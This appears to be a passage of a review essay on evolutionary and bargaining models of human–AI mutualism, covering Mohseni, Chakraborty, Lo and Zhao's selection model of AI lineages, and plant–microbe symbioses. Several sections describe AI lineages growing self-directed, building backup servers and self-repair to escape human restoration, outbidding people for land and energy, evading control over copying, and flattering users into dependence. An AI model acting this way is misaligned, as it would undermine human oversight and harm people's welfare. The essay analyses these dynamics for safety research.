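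One very generous AI lineage is not enough to make cooperation last, because if it provides all the help to humans, the other lineages can keep their resources and outgrow it. In Mohseni's simulated transition, selection brings forward the point at which people become worse off than they were before AI. That point comes 75% of the way through the transition when the mix of variants is fixed, but at 68%, 49% and 29% under slow, medium and fast selection.

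Humans may also bargain as separate groups. If several identical groups can supply what AI systems need, they undercut each other until each gets no more than its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal. A group that controls something irreplaceable, such as the chip supply chain, does much better. In one calculation, an elite of 5% of people stays above its old standard of living until AI systems are 92% independent of humans, even if those systems don't care about it at all. Everyone else needs AI systems to give their welfare a weight of 0.81 when the systems are only half independent. Mohseni notes that this gap comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose.

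### What a critic could reject

Mohseni assumes, rather than shows, that AI systems will become independent. Other assumptions are that greater capability brings more bargaining power, that people would lose more than AI systems if talks failed, and that people could do relatively less damage in return. If new kinds of work for people keep appearing, as some economists expect, exchange could continue.

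The end of mutualism also doesn't have to hurt anyone. If AI systems could get everything they want without taking what people have, people would keep their old standard of living even if talks failed. Mohseni accepts this, but replies that AI systems with insatiable goals would want people's resources too, and could take them without violence by outbidding people for land and energy.

Another reply is that laws could protect people who have no leverage. Mohseni answers that somebody has to enforce the laws. If the enforcer is an AI system, it matters whether that system cares about people, and if the protection is a constraint built into AI systems, the constraint is a form of alignment. This answer makes the main conclusion hard to refute, but partly because it widens the definition of alignment. A system with a fixed rule to leave people a third of the resources would not need to give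 human welfare any weight. The argument that alignment must be nearly perfect applies to systems that weigh people's interests against their own goals, not to systems that follow such a rule. Selection would still act on the rule, because a variant without it would keep more resources.

The selection result also assumes that variants keeping more resources grow faster, which is true if they grow by reinvesting. But if people decide which systems to copy, a variant that gives them more may get more hardware in return, as in the earlier examples of reciprocity. Mohseni can treat the loss of customers as a sanction on variants that give less, but customers can impose it only while their money or approval still affects which variants get hardware.

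### Governance as a stabilizer

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, is more hopeful. The paper proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which both sides benefit and institutions keep AI development reversible and within bounds. Its model follows people and AI systems through physical, psychological and social conditions that affect one another. A version with a single variable shows how it works. Near equilibrium:

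level of wellbeing = outside support / (self-limits + governance − mutual benefit)

With outside support of 1, self-limits of 0.5, governance of 0.3 and mutual benefit of 0.4, the level is 2.5. Raising mutual benefit to 0.6 doubles the level to 5. If mutual benefit stays at 0.4 and governance rises to 0.7, the level halves to 1.25, but the system moves further from the point where mutual benefit exceeds self-limits and governance combined and stability is no longer guaranteed.

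Chakraborty concludes that both reciprocity and governance strengthen coexistence. In the proofs, more governance makes the condition for stability easier to meet. More reciprocity raises the level at which both sides settle, but it makes the stability condition harder to meet because it enters with the opposite sign to governance. The claim that reciprocity enlarges the region of coexistence rests on simulations, in which more benefit to humans moved the system from AI domination to coexistence, and more benefit to AI systems helped only up to a point.

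In the simulations, Chakraborty varied the initial levels of AI development and governance. Of 1,225 starting points, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to AI domination and 7% to a state in which neither side gained much. The initial level of AI development affected the outcome most. From the standard starting point, an index of coexistence reached 0.99 with moderate governance, 0.32 with none and 0.35 with too much. Too much governance prevented domination but stifled useful development.

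These numbers come from invented parameters, and the benefit of governance is partly assumed, because the equations include governance as a stabilizing force. Chakraborty acknowledges that the AI systems in the model cannot hide information or act strategically. They also continue to need people for data, energy, maintenance and legal permission. In Mohseni's terms, Chakraborty studies how to manage the relationship while θ is well below 1. Mohseni asks what happens when AI systems no longer depend on people, so the two papers do not contradict each other.

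### Whether faster evolution is an advantage

In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found that the slower-evolving species in a mutualism is likely to get the larger share of the benefits. This contrasts with the Red Queen effect, the name biologists give to the benefit of evolving quickly. AI systems may go through 25 to 120 generations in one human generation, which would make humans the slower-evolving party.

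Suppose a partnership produces 10 units, and members of each species are born to demand either 6 or 4. If both partners demand 6, the partnership fails and both get nothing. Demanding 4 always brings 4 units, so demanding 6 brings more on average only if more than two thirds of possible partners demand 4. If both populations start evenly split, members that demand 4 do better in both. The faster-evolving population shifts toward demanding 4 first. Once more than two thirds of it demand 4, members of the slower population do better by demanding 6, and the slower population keeps the larger share. In a related book chapter, Bergstrom and Lachmann explain that slow evolution prevents a species from changing its behavior quickly, so that it can in effect commit to a threat.

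The effect is easy to reverse. If the possible demands are 9 and 1, demanding 9 yields more than demanding 1 as long as more than one partner in nine demands 1. From the same starting point, the fast population comes to demand 9 first, and the slow one has to settle for 1. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, found that rewards, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can also switch the advantage from one side to the other. Later work traced the long-run Red King effect to how efficiently selection acts in each population, not to generation time or mutation rate, so a shorter generation time alone would not determine which side gains the advantage.

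*The Evolution of Extortion* (2012) studies "extortioners", strategies for repeated games that make sure any increase in their own payoff exceeds the other player's by a fixed percentage. It finds that when two populations evolve against each other, these strategies benefit the one that evolves more slowly.

The Red King effect offers people little reassurance. It determines how two species divide a surplus that neither can produce alone, so it disappears if AI systems no longer need people. It also arises because the fast population adapts to the slow one's current behaviour without foresight. An AI system that could look ahead might hold out for a better deal, and a developer could commit the system to a demand by fixing its behaviour.

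### Mixed populations

Researchers have also studied how AI agents affect cooperation among the people around them. In 2024, Filippo Zimmaro and colleagues modelled human-like players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with two kinds of AI agent. "Samaritan" agents help everybody, including those who don't help others, while "discriminatory" agents help only players they judge to be cooperative. Discriminatory agents produced more cooperation when players responded strongly to differences in payoff, but Samaritan agents produced more when players responded weakly.

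In 2024, Arend Hintze and Christoph Adami studied the public goods game, in which each member of a group can put 1 unit into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by a factor and divided equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. In a group of five, a contributor gets back a fifth of the multiplied unit, so contributing raises a member's own payoff only if the factor is above 5. Hintze and Adami compared AI agents that always contribute, agents whose willingness to contribute is controlled by the players, and agents that imitate the players. Only the imitating agents lowered the factor at which cooperation evolved.

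For example, if one of the five members is an agent that copies you, contributing puts 2 units into the pot instead of 1, so you gain by contributing once the factor is above 2.5. An agent that always contributes makes everybody richer, but it gives you no new reason to contribute because it adds the same amount whatever you do.

In both models, people have almost all the influence. Designers or players determine how the AI agents behave, and the agents' payoffs do not affect whether they multiply or disappear. A Samaritan agent can therefore keep helping players who give nothing back without risking its survival. If agents had to earn the resources they run on and competed for hardware, discriminatory agents would outcompete Samaritans wherever many players gave nothing back, and agents that took help without giving any would outcompete both.

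## A model in which AI lineages depend on human help

In the earlier example, a self-directed variant grew by a factor of 1.5 per cycle and a helpful one by 1.4, and the self-directed variant took about 67 cycles to reach half the population. That calculation assumed no failures. Suppose instead that each cycle has a 2% chance of a failure that stops every instance, and that people then restart only the instances that have helped them. There is a 74% chance of at least one such failure within 67 cycles, and the first would wipe out the self-directed variant.

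Lo and Zhao build their model of coevolution on this possibility. Helping people slows a lineage's growth in normal times but can act as insurance against disaster. The instances don't have to understand this or care about anybody, because a lineage that happens to help people still recovers better. This benefit can also disappear, and the growth of the AI population could itself cause several of the changes that would end it.

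### Failures that hit a whole lineage

Instances of one lineage may share weights, data centres and power supplies, so a single fault can stop them all. To show how many instances can run at once, Lo and Zhao cite the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI reported running simultaneously on one mathematical problem in September 2026. A shortage of hardware or energy, or a coordinated shutdown, could also stop a whole lineage. Lo and Zhao call any such event a shock.

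Shared risk changes which behaviour selection favours. Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, imagine animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. Each generation has a 75% chance of sun. If it is sunny, valley nests produce three offspring each and plateau nests produce none. If it rains, the valley floods and only the plateau nests succeed. An individual does best by always choosing the valley. In a simulation, a lineage whose members always did so grew from 10 to nearly 16 million in 13 generations. By then it was about 500 times as large as a lineage whose members chose the valley 75% of the time. Then it rained, and the larger lineage died out. The other lineage survived and had 174 million members by generation 25.

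Growth compounds, so a single growth factor of zero wipes out a lineage, however much it grew before. In the long run, selection therefore favours the lineage with the highest expected logarithm of growth, which may not be the one with the highest average growth. In their companion paper, Lo and Zhao relate this to the Kelly criterion, a rule for gamblers who keep reinvesting their winnings and so should never stake everything on the likely winner.

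As with rule-following, mixing pays only because all members of a lineage face the same risk at the same time.

### How much help selection favours

In the model, an instance either spends some of its resources on a service to people or puts everything into making copies. After a shock, people restore some of the instances, and the lineage may also be able to restore some by itself. These are the quantities involved:

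- *f* is the share of a lineage's instances that help people in each generation. Successors inherit it.
- *p* is the probability that a generation brings a shock.
- *c* is the cost of helping, as a share of the copies an instance would otherwise make.
- *m* is the number of instances that one self-directed instance carries into the next generation when there is no shock.
- *s* is targeting accuracy, the probability that people restore an instance that has helped them. They restore a self-directed instance with probability 1 − s, so s is 1 if they never make a mistake and 1/2 if they choose at random.
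- *r* = 2s − 1 is the difference between those two probabilities.
- *h_H* is human repair capacity, the number of instances that each restored instance carries into the next generation.
- *h_A* is self-repair capacity, the number of instances per existing instance that the lineage brings back without people.

On average, one instance then carries the following numbers into the next generation:

| | Shock | Normal generation |
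|---|---|---|
| Helpful instance | s × h_H + h_A | m(1 − c) |
| Self-directed instance | (1 − s) × h_H + h_A | m |

A lineage in which a share f of instances help has an expected log growth of:

p × ln[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f × r × h_H] + (1 − p) × ln[m(1 − f × c)]

The first bracket is the lineage's growth factor in a shock, and the second is its growth factor in a normal generation. More help raises the first and lowers the second.

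Suppose shocks have a probability of 0.02 and helping costs a tenth of an instance's copies. Let people judge perfectly, with h_H = 1, and let the lineage be unable to repair itself. If m is 1.5, a typical run of 50 generations, with one shock, looks like this:

| Share of instances that help | Growth factor, normal | Growth factor, shock | Size after 50 generations, for each instance at the start |
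|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.485 | 0.1 | 26 million |
| 20% | 1.47 | 0.2 | 32 million |
| 50% | 1.425 | 0.5 | 17 million |
| 100% | 1.35 | 1 | 2.4 million |

The lineage that never helps has the highest average growth factor, 1.47 against 1.44 for the lineage with 20% helpers, but it cannot survive a shock. If failures struck instances separately, it would outgrow the others. In each generation, an instance that helped would then gain an average of 0.02 copies from restoration and lose an average of 0.147 by helping.

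Lo and Zhao find the best share for any combination of values by maximizing expected log growth. If people give no rewards in normal times and judge better than chance, the result is:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

If the formula gives less than 0, selection favours no help, and if it gives more than 1, every instance helps. The term p/c is the value of help as insurance, which is higher when shocks are common and helping requires little sacrifice. The next term is subtracted because people restore some self-directed instances by mistake, which protects them even though they don't help. The last term is subtracted because self-repair makes human restoration less valuable. The normal growth factor m does not appear because it multiplies the growth of helpful and self-directed instances equally.

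With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, the formula gives these results:

| Targeting accuracy (s) | Self-repair relative to human repair (h_A/h_H) | Share of instances that help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.146 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.037 |
| 0.855 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.204 or more | 0 |

Even in the best case, four out of five instances do nothing for people. In this example, selection would still favour no help if people restored 85 of every 100 helpful instances and only 15 of every 100 self-directed ones, even though that means they discriminate quite well. A lineage that can do a fifth of the repair people can do for it also has no use for the insurance, however well people judge.

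If people choose at random whom to help, selection favours not helping people, even in a lineage that would die without them. Dependence on humans, in which Butler placed his hopes, therefore works only if people can tell who has helped them.

### Rewards in normal times

People can also reward help as they receive it, without waiting for a disaster. Let B be the reward an instance gets in a normal generation if people choose to reward it, measured as a share of its normal number of copies. People choose with the same accuracy as before. If r × B is at least c, the lineage loses nothing overall by helping, and selection favours a lineage in which every instance helps. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, with r in place of relatedness.

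When c = 0.10 and people judge with an accuracy of 0.95, a reward of about 11% is enough for this. A reward of 5% still raises the favoured share from 0.146 to 0.31. If accuracy falls to 0.6, the reward needed rises to 50%.

AI systems today get most of their resources from everyday payments by customers and investors, so this version of the model seems closer to present conditions than the version with restoration alone. Whether those payments reward help depends on what the buyers can see. A company may pay well for a system that serves it at other people's expense, and the money then rewards self-directed behaviour or something more harmful.

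### How the advantage can disappear

A lineage can protect itself against shocks by investing in its own backup servers, spare hardware or ability to move to other machines. Tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves measure part of this ability. In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage divides its resources between copying, helping people and building self-repair. Helping uses c units of resources and brings back r × h_H extra instances in a shock, so each unit of resources put into helping gives r × h_H/c units of protection. With an accuracy of 0.95, c = 0.10 and h_H = 1, that is 9 units.

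If a unit of resources spent on self-repair yields less than 9, selection favours no self-repair beyond what the lineage already has without spending anything. Above 9, selection favours giving people no help. Near the switching point, the lineage spends about 1.5% of its resources on protection either way, but the spending shifts from helping people to backup servers once the yield passes 9. To people, this would look like a sudden withdrawal of help after a small improvement in technology. Self-repair that takes no resources would instead reduce help gradually. More accurate judgement or greater human repair capacity would raise the switching point, and it would fall if helping took more resources.

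If people can restore only a limited number of instances, growth in the number of instances can weaken the insurance without any new technology. Suppose people can restore at most a million instances after a shock, and each lineage can restore 5% of its instances without human help. With an accuracy of 0.95, the favoured share of helpers is 0.091 when there are a million instances and 0.037 when there are two million. It reaches zero at about 2.7 million, because human help divided among that many instances is worth too little to each.

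The loss is permanent if a self-directed population can keep growing without human help. Otherwise, shocks stop the population from growing without limit, and help may return if they cut it back far enough. Lo and Zhao give the condition for growth without people as:

p × ln(h_A) + (1 − p) × ln(m) > 0

This is very easy to satisfy when growth has no limit. If a shock comes once every 50 generations on average and the lineage grows by half in each of the others, it needs to save only one instance in about 425 million, because each survivor would have about 425 million descendants after 49 normal generations. Chips and electricity would run out long before then. Once they did, the number of instances would stop rising, and the human help available to each would stop shrinking.

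Dilution also depends on what kind of help people give. Replacing burnt-out hardware takes more work when there are more machines, but a software patch can repair every instance that shares the faulty code, so its value to each instance does not fall as the population grows. Lo and Zhao assume help of the first kind when they study dilution and help of the second kind when they study how the two populations affect each other.

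### When people stop judging

Somebody also has to find out which instances have been helpful, which takes time and money. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who judge carefully and those who restore instances at random. In the running example, if careful judges are right 95% of the time and there is no self-repair, selection favours any help only when at least 79% of people judge carefully. With fewer careful judges, the random choices bring overall accuracy down to 0.855 or less.

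If helpful AI benefits everybody equally, careful judges put in effort that others avoid and get nothing extra in return. They therefore have fewer descendants, and careful judging dies out. This is the same problem as in the public goods game, with a population of AI systems that have a reason to help as the public good.

Careful judging can survive if the judges keep some of the benefit for themselves, but it has a tipping point. Suppose judging is worth the effort only when at least 10% of AI instances help. In the example, this requires about 92% of people to judge carefully. If slightly fewer do, some of them stop because the benefit is too small, AI systems become less helpful, and the benefit shrinks further. The process runs in reverse when the share is slightly above 92%. The tipping point falls as AI becomes more important to people's lives, because help is then worth more. The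 survival of judging can therefore depend on whether AI becomes important before judges become too rare.

Natural selection among people is a strange way to represent this choice, because people don't inherit a fixed tendency to evaluate software and can change their minds much faster than generations turn over. But the free-rider problem doesn't depend on heredity. A company that pays for thorough audits also bears a cost that its competitors avoid by relying on the published results. The model's bigger omission is collective action, since people often pay for public goods through taxes and hire specialists to provide them. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions and collective decisions could change the result.

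### Enough help for people to survive

Even if selection favours some help, it may not favour enough. Lo and Zhao describe the growth of the human population with a simple formula:

human growth = growth without AI + exposure × [f × benefit − (1 − f) × harm]

In this model, benefit is how much helpful activity adds to human growth per unit of exposure, and harm is how much self-directed activity subtracts from it per unit of exposure. Exposure measures how strongly AI affects people, and it rises with the number of AI instances per person.

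If AI instances multiply faster than people, exposure keeps rising. Lo and Zhao define the required share as the smallest share of helpers that keeps human growth from turning negative as exposure approaches its upper limit:

required share = (harm − growth without AI / maximum exposure) / (benefit + harm)

If exposure has no upper limit, people's own growth eventually makes no difference and only benefit and harm matter. The required share of helpers is then one half if benefit and harm are equal, and one third if the benefit is twice the harm. In the running example, selection favours at most 20% helpers. For people to break even at that share, a helpful instance must do four times as much good as a self-directed one does harm. It must do about 6 times as much with 14.6% helpers, and about 26 times as much with 3.7%.

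The conditions for human survival are therefore stricter than the conditions for help to exist. Suppose the required share is 10%. Without self-repair, people's accuracy then has to exceed 0.915 for humans to survive, compared with 0.855 for help to exist. With perfect accuracy, self-repair has to stay below about 10% of human capacity for humans to survive, compared with 20% for help to exist. Between these limits, people would still see AI systems helping them and might think the relationship was working, even though the human population was heading for decline.

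Lo and Zhao prove what happens in the long run if an AI population can outgrow the human population without human help. If the favoured share stays above the required share, both populations grow without limit. If it stays below, the number of AI instances per person grows without limit and the human population shrinks towards zero. Dilution and free-riding can each cause this second outcome by reducing help to nothing, provided that a wholly self-directed AI population would do enough harm to make the human population shrink.

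### A race between help and harm

So far, human repair capacity has not depended on the number of people. Lo and Zhao then let it rise and fall with the human population, which creates a feedback loop. More people can do more repairs, so AI systems gain more from helping them, and more help allows the population to grow. If the population shrinks, its repair work becomes less valuable and AI systems have less reason to help people.

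In one set of simulations, the probability of a shock is 0.10 per AI generation, the cost of helping is 0.20, people's accuracy is 0.98, and h_A is 0.5. The required share is 0.32. Selection favours that much help only once human repair capacity is about six times the lineage's own, and human capacity starts below that level. The human population can still grow at first, because there are few AI instances to harm it. The outcome depends on whether the human population becomes large enough to attract sufficient help before AI becomes common enough to make that population shrink.

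The outcome of many of these races depends on chance. In one run, five shocks hit the AI population during the first human generation and slowed its growth. The helpful share passed 0.32 in the fourth human generation, and people then prospered indefinitely. Another run had the same starting conditions but only one shock in the first human generation. AI spread faster, the human population began to shrink before there was enough help, and the helpful share fell to zero. People won the race within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 random sequences of shocks.

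That figure comes from one set of invented values, so it isn't an estimate of humanity's chances. It does show that knowing every parameter might not be enough to predict the outcome. The figure also depends on the odd assumption that shocks hurt only AI systems. In the model, a failure that stops every instance gives people more time, but a real one could shut down hospitals, payments and food deliveries that had come to rely on AI. Lo and Zhao consider people's vulnerability to AI failures in an appendix but leave it out of this simulation.

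### AI systems that cannot repair themselves

However, Lo and Zhao prove that if a lineage has no self-repair at all, AI cannot drive the human population to zero, even if selection favours too little help. As people become fewer, they restore fewer instances, so each shock cuts the AI population more deeply. The harm to people then falls, and their numbers can recover.

In a simulation of this case, people's accuracy is 0.80 and selection favours a helper share of 20%, again below the required 32%. The AI population grows, the number of people falls, repair capacity falls with it, and the AI population collapses. The number of people then recovers, and the AI population starts to grow again. The helper share stays at 20% throughout, because without self-repair the number of people affects how fast every lineage grows but not which one grows fastest.

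This protection is weak. The proof rules out a human population that shrinks towards zero forever, but it allows deep and repeated crashes. It also assumes that a population can recover however small it becomes, and the simulation tracks the logarithms of both populations, so neither population can reach zero. A real human population could become too small to sustain itself before the AI population collapsed. The proof also requires a limit on how much AI can affect people. Mohseni's bargaining model similarly found that people could do badly even when AI systems depended on them completely.

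### What nobody has measured

Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They define a shock as a shared failure that eliminates every instance nobody restores. The probability of a shock is especially uncertain because they have no record of past events that fit this definition. Targeting accuracy, self-repair and the effect of AI on human population growth are also difficult to estimate.

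To see how much this matters, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values. The probability of a shock ranged from 0.1% to 5%, the cost of helping from 2% to 50%, and the required share from 10% to 90%. They divided accuracy into two parts. Evaluators' error rate in classifying instances was as high as 30%, and institutions acted on the classifications between 50% and 100% of the time. If evaluators are right 90% of the time and institutions follow them 90% of the time, the combined accuracy is only 0.82, which is too low to sustain any help in the running example.

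| Change to the assumptions | Combinations in which selection favours enough help |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Required share of 2–20% | 5.5% |
| Errors of at most 5%, and institutions that follow the evaluators at least 90% of the time | 10.4% |
| Shock probability of 1–10% | 11.9% |
| Cost of helping of 0.5–5% | 20.1% |
| All four changes | 99.7% |
| Only a reward worth 20% of an instance's normal copies | 36.4% |

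The percentages mostly reflect the ranges chosen by Lo and Zhao, who warn against reading them as probabilities. Comparing the rows is more informative. Rewards in normal times have a larger effect than any other single change, probably because they don't depend on disasters being common. All the rows assume that AI systems can't repair themselves. If their capacity for self-repair is a tenth of human capacity, selection favours no help at all in 95% of the original combinations.

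The result also depends on the length of a generation. Suppose shocks occur every 12.5 years on average and helping always reduces the number of copies made in a generation by a tenth. If a generation lasts three months, p is 0.02 and at most 20% of instances help. If it lasts a year, p is 0.08 and the limit is 80%. Lo and Zhao mention this dependence in a footnote, but it makes the formula much harder to apply, because companies do not retrain, update and replace their systems on a single schedule.

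### Assumptions about people

Lo and Zhao assume how AI affects human numbers rather than deriving it from production, consumption or competition for resources, an approach economists call a reduced form. Their pessimistic results depend on the assumption that self-directed activity harms people, because without it the required share would be zero. The assumption is plausible if AI systems compete with people for land and energy. The harm could also be less direct. For example, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions might stop serving people whose participation they no longer need. But an AI system that makes and sells something useful purely to pay for its own copies would count as self-directed, even though its customers gained from the trade.

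Population size is also a poor measure of how well people are doing. Birth rates have generally fallen as countries became richer, so AI could make people's lives better without making them more numerous. People could also remain numerous but have little wealth or influence.

### How quickly selection works

In the simulated race, AI behaviour adjusts at once to whatever share of helpers grows fastest, though Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real adjustment could take far longer. In the running example with perfect targeting and no self-repair, a lineage with 20% helpers grows only about 0.4% faster per generation, on average, than one with 10%. If the lineage with 20% starts at a hundredth of the other's size, it would take at least 1,180 generations on average to catch up, or about 290 years at three months per generation.

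Lo and Zhao also simulated populations in which penalties and rewards had first made most AIs helpful. After these incentives ended, the average share of helpers stayed at or above 87% for the first human generation, even though selection ultimately favoured shares of 20% to 48%. The population typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to get close to those levels, or 12 to 45 human generations if each spans 50 AI generations. Decades of good behaviour would therefore be weak evidence of what selection will eventually sustain. More generally, Lo and Zhao find that human control over copying can favour real help, the appearance of help or evasion, and that any help it establishes may fade once control ends.

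The delay could be much shorter if AI systems learn and redesign themselves. In Lo and Zhao's comparison of the three kinds of evolution, systems that redesign themselves adjust fastest if they learn effectively enough. A shorter delay would make the assumption of immediate adjustment more realistic, but it would also give people less time to respond when help stopped being beneficial.

### When a lineage acts as one

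The insurance works best if some instances of a lineage help while others don't, and if people treat each instance according to its own behaviour, but neither condition is certain to hold. After a failure, a company would normally restart a whole service without checking what each copy had done. If it instead judged the lineage by its overall record, the lineage might need to help only enough to pass, or might lose everything because of a few bad instances, and the formula covers neither case.

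In an appendix, Lo and Zhao examine a lineage whose instances all take the same action in each generation. Mixing then offers no protection, because either every instance has just helped or none has when a shock hits. Selection favours always helping or never helping, except in the rare case of a tie.

In the running example, a lineage that always helps shrinks by 10% per normal generation relative to a self-directed lineage, which never helps. Over the 49 normal generations that accompany an average shock, it becomes about 175 times smaller than the self-directed lineage. Helping is therefore an advantage only if the fraction of the helping lineage that survives the shock is at least 175 times the fraction of the self-directed one. Without self-repair, this requires an accuracy of at least 0.994. With perfect accuracy, it requires self-repair to stay below 0.6% of human capacity. When instances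 act independently, the corresponding limits are 0.855 and 20%.

But if a lineage meets these conditions, all its instances help, instead of at most a fifth. Real lineages probably fall in between, since instances with the same weights tend to respond similarly to similar requests but work for different people on different tasks.

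## Evidence from biology: partnerships between unequal species

Nobody has measured how accurately people can reward helpful AI instances and withhold rewards from the rest, but biologists have measured something similar in plants. Many plants and animals depend on microbes that reproduce far faster than they do, and some of these partnerships are hundreds of millions of years old. Others have ended, so biologists can look for what the lasting ones have in common.

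### Soybeans and their bacteria

Soybeans and other legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in nodules, small swellings on their roots. The bacteria fix nitrogen, meaning they turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Fixing nitrogen takes energy that a bacterium could otherwise use for its own growth. Several strains usually infect the same plant, so a strain that fixed no nitrogen, which biologists call a cheat, could live off a plant that its competitors kept healthy. Legumes can't reliably keep cheats out, so it was unclear why cheats hadn't taken over.

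In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues reported forcing bacteria to cheat by replacing the air around some nodules with a mixture of argon and oxygen, which cut nitrogen fixation to about 1% of normal. Nodules containing the same strain in ordinary air served as controls. The team treated whole plants, then half of a plant's roots, and then single nodules. Each time, the bacteria that fixed almost no nitrogen multiplied less, and overall their reproductive success fell by about half. A shortage of nitrogen probably wasn't the reason, because the team estimated that even 1% of the normal rate gave the bacteria enough nitrogen to quadruple in the ten days of the single-nodule experiment.

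The plants seem to have restricted the bacteria's oxygen. Within 48 hours, oxygen levels had fallen inside the nodules that had stopped fixing nitrogen. This is a *sanction*, a penalty that one partner imposes on another for failing to cooperate.

Because all the bacteria belonged to one strain, the plants must have responded to what the bacteria did and not to any inherited difference between them. People could likewise reward AI systems for results without knowing anything about how they work. But a plant uses the nitrogen itself, so a bacterium can't easily fake supplying it. Somebody who buys legal advice from an AI system may not find out for years whether it was any good.

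Even in legumes, sanctions have not eliminated cheats. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions*, a conference paper, suggests that some cheats escape by sharing a nodule with bacteria that do fix nitrogen. Mixed nodules are common in wild lupines. Soybeans impose only partial sanctions on nodules that fix nitrogen at an intermediate rate.

Suppose a nodule full of cheats gets half the resources of a nodule full of fixers, and an evenly mixed one gets three quarters. Suppose also that fixing nitrogen reduces a bacterium's offspring by a fifth. The table shows how well each kind of bacterium then reproduces.

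| | Fixers | Cheats |
|---|---|---|
| In a nodule with only their own kind | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| In a mixed nodule | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Fixers do better than cheats if every nodule holds one kind of bacterium, but cheats start to gain ground once more than two thirds of each kind live in mixed nodules. An AI product assembled from several models, like those Drexler describes, resembles a mixed nodule because a component that contributes nothing, or does harm, may survive if the other components work well.

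The same paper raises the possibility that bacteria chemically alter the plant's metabolism so that they do well whether or not they help the plant. An AI system that flatters its users or makes them dependent could likewise keep them as customers without benefiting them.

### Plants and root fungi

Legumes sanction bacteria they have already let in. More broadly, *partner choice* means that a host gives more to better partners. Biologists have looked for this in the much older partnership between plants and arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, which live partly inside roots. According to *Mechanisms of cooperation in the plants-arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi-bacteria continuum*, this partnership goes back 400 million years and includes the vast majority of land plants. The fungi supply the plants with phosphorus and other minerals from the soil and receive sugars and fats in return.

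In experiments with labelled carbon, plants sent more carbon to the parts of a fungus that had access to more phosphorus. *Carbon–phosphorus exchange rate constrains density–speed trade-off in arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal growth*, published in February 2026, used robotic imaging to follow whole fungal networks as they grew and estimated the exchange from their shape. Strains grew very differently, but on the same host they all received about the same amount of carbon for each unit of phosphorus, so a strain that delivered twice as much phosphorus received about twice as much carbon.

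Plants may not be choosing between partners, even though the exchange resembles a market. *Digging Deeper*, a review of related fungi that live on tree roots, describes a pine that sent more carbon to root tips containing more nitrogen, whether or not a fungus lived there. The tree may simply have been feeding the places where it found nitrogen. Alternatively, plants may have no other use for the carbon they give fungi, in which case they lose very little by giving it.

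*From invitation to eviction* (Korai, Korai and colleagues, 2026) sets a strict standard for calling something a sanction. Researchers have to measure how much each fungus contributes, show that the plant treats low contributors worse, and show that those fungi then grow or reproduce less. By this standard, the paper concludes, there is good evidence that plants direct more resources to some places than others, but not yet that they sanction individual fungi. Plants do dismantle the structures through which they trade with a fungus, but a fungus that loses one such structure remains connected to the root elsewhere. Similarly, a customer who cancels a subscription has little effect on a large AI lineage.

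A reward tied to results can favour good partners even if no one identifies them, as long as it goes to whoever produced the results. Whether cheats can collect the reward matters more than whether the partner giving it chooses who receives it.

Fungi also influence the plant's side of the exchange. Korai and colleagues report that fungi release molecules that alter plants' signalling and immune responses. *Restricting mutualistic partners to enforce trade reliance* (2016) presents a theoretical model in which a fungus can devote resources to reducing the plant's own ability to take up phosphorus. This can benefit the fungus, because a plant that can't get phosphorus for itself has to trade for it.

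Selection can therefore make one partner dependent on the other, as well as act on dependence that already exists. AI variants may keep their customers longer if users lose the skills to manage without them. People could use the same strategy by keeping AI systems unable to run their own power supplies or repair their own hardware.

### Inherited partners

Some microbes pass directly from parent to offspring, so they spread only if their hosts reproduce. *Microbial evolution and transitions along the parasite-mutualist continuum* (Drew, Stevens and King, 2021) describes an experiment on jellyfish and the algae that live inside them. Algae that could reach new jellyfish only by inheritance evolved to be more cooperative and helped their hosts grow. When algae could spread only between unrelated jellyfish, they evolved to multiply and disperse faster, and the jellyfish did worse.

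Mitochondria, the structures that release energy in the cells of animals and plants, are an extreme case. They descend from free-living bacteria, but now pass from parent to offspring inside cells and cannot live anywhere else. *Evolutionary Transitions in Bacterial Symbiosis* (Sachs, Skophammer and Regus, 2011) compared 14 well-studied partnerships between bacteria and larger organisms. In seven, including mitochondria, the bacteria are inherited and have no known life outside the host. None of these seven showed any sign of breaking down. In four of the other seven, some of the bacteria had gone back to living on their own.

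An inherited microbe benefits only from the success of hosts that pass it on. *Wolbachia*, a common bacterium of insects, is inherited through eggs, so male hosts cannot transmit it. Some strains kill their hosts' sons or turn them into females. An AI lineage that can survive only as long as one company does would similarly benefit from the company's success, whatever happened to its customers or former employees.

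Unlike partners that a host inherits from its parents, current AI lineages spread between servers and between customers. A lineage can spread whether or not its users have children or are even doing well, as long as somebody pays for it.

### How mutualisms end

In a 2006 review, Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms distinguished three ways a mutualism can end: one partner becomes a parasite, one partner becomes independent, or the partners die out. Sachs and colleagues later looked for the first two on a family tree of 350 bacterial species and counted 72 changes in how the bacteria live. *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* did a similar analysis of seed plants that had given up their root fungi.

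| Outcome | How often researchers found it |
|---|---|
| A bacterial partner becomes a parasite | 1 of the 72 changes; none of the 14 well-studied partnerships |
| A bacterial partner becomes independent | 1 of the 72 changes; 4 of the 14 partnerships |
| A plant gives up its root fungi | About 25 times |
| The partners die out | Unknown, because a family tree of living species doesn't record it |

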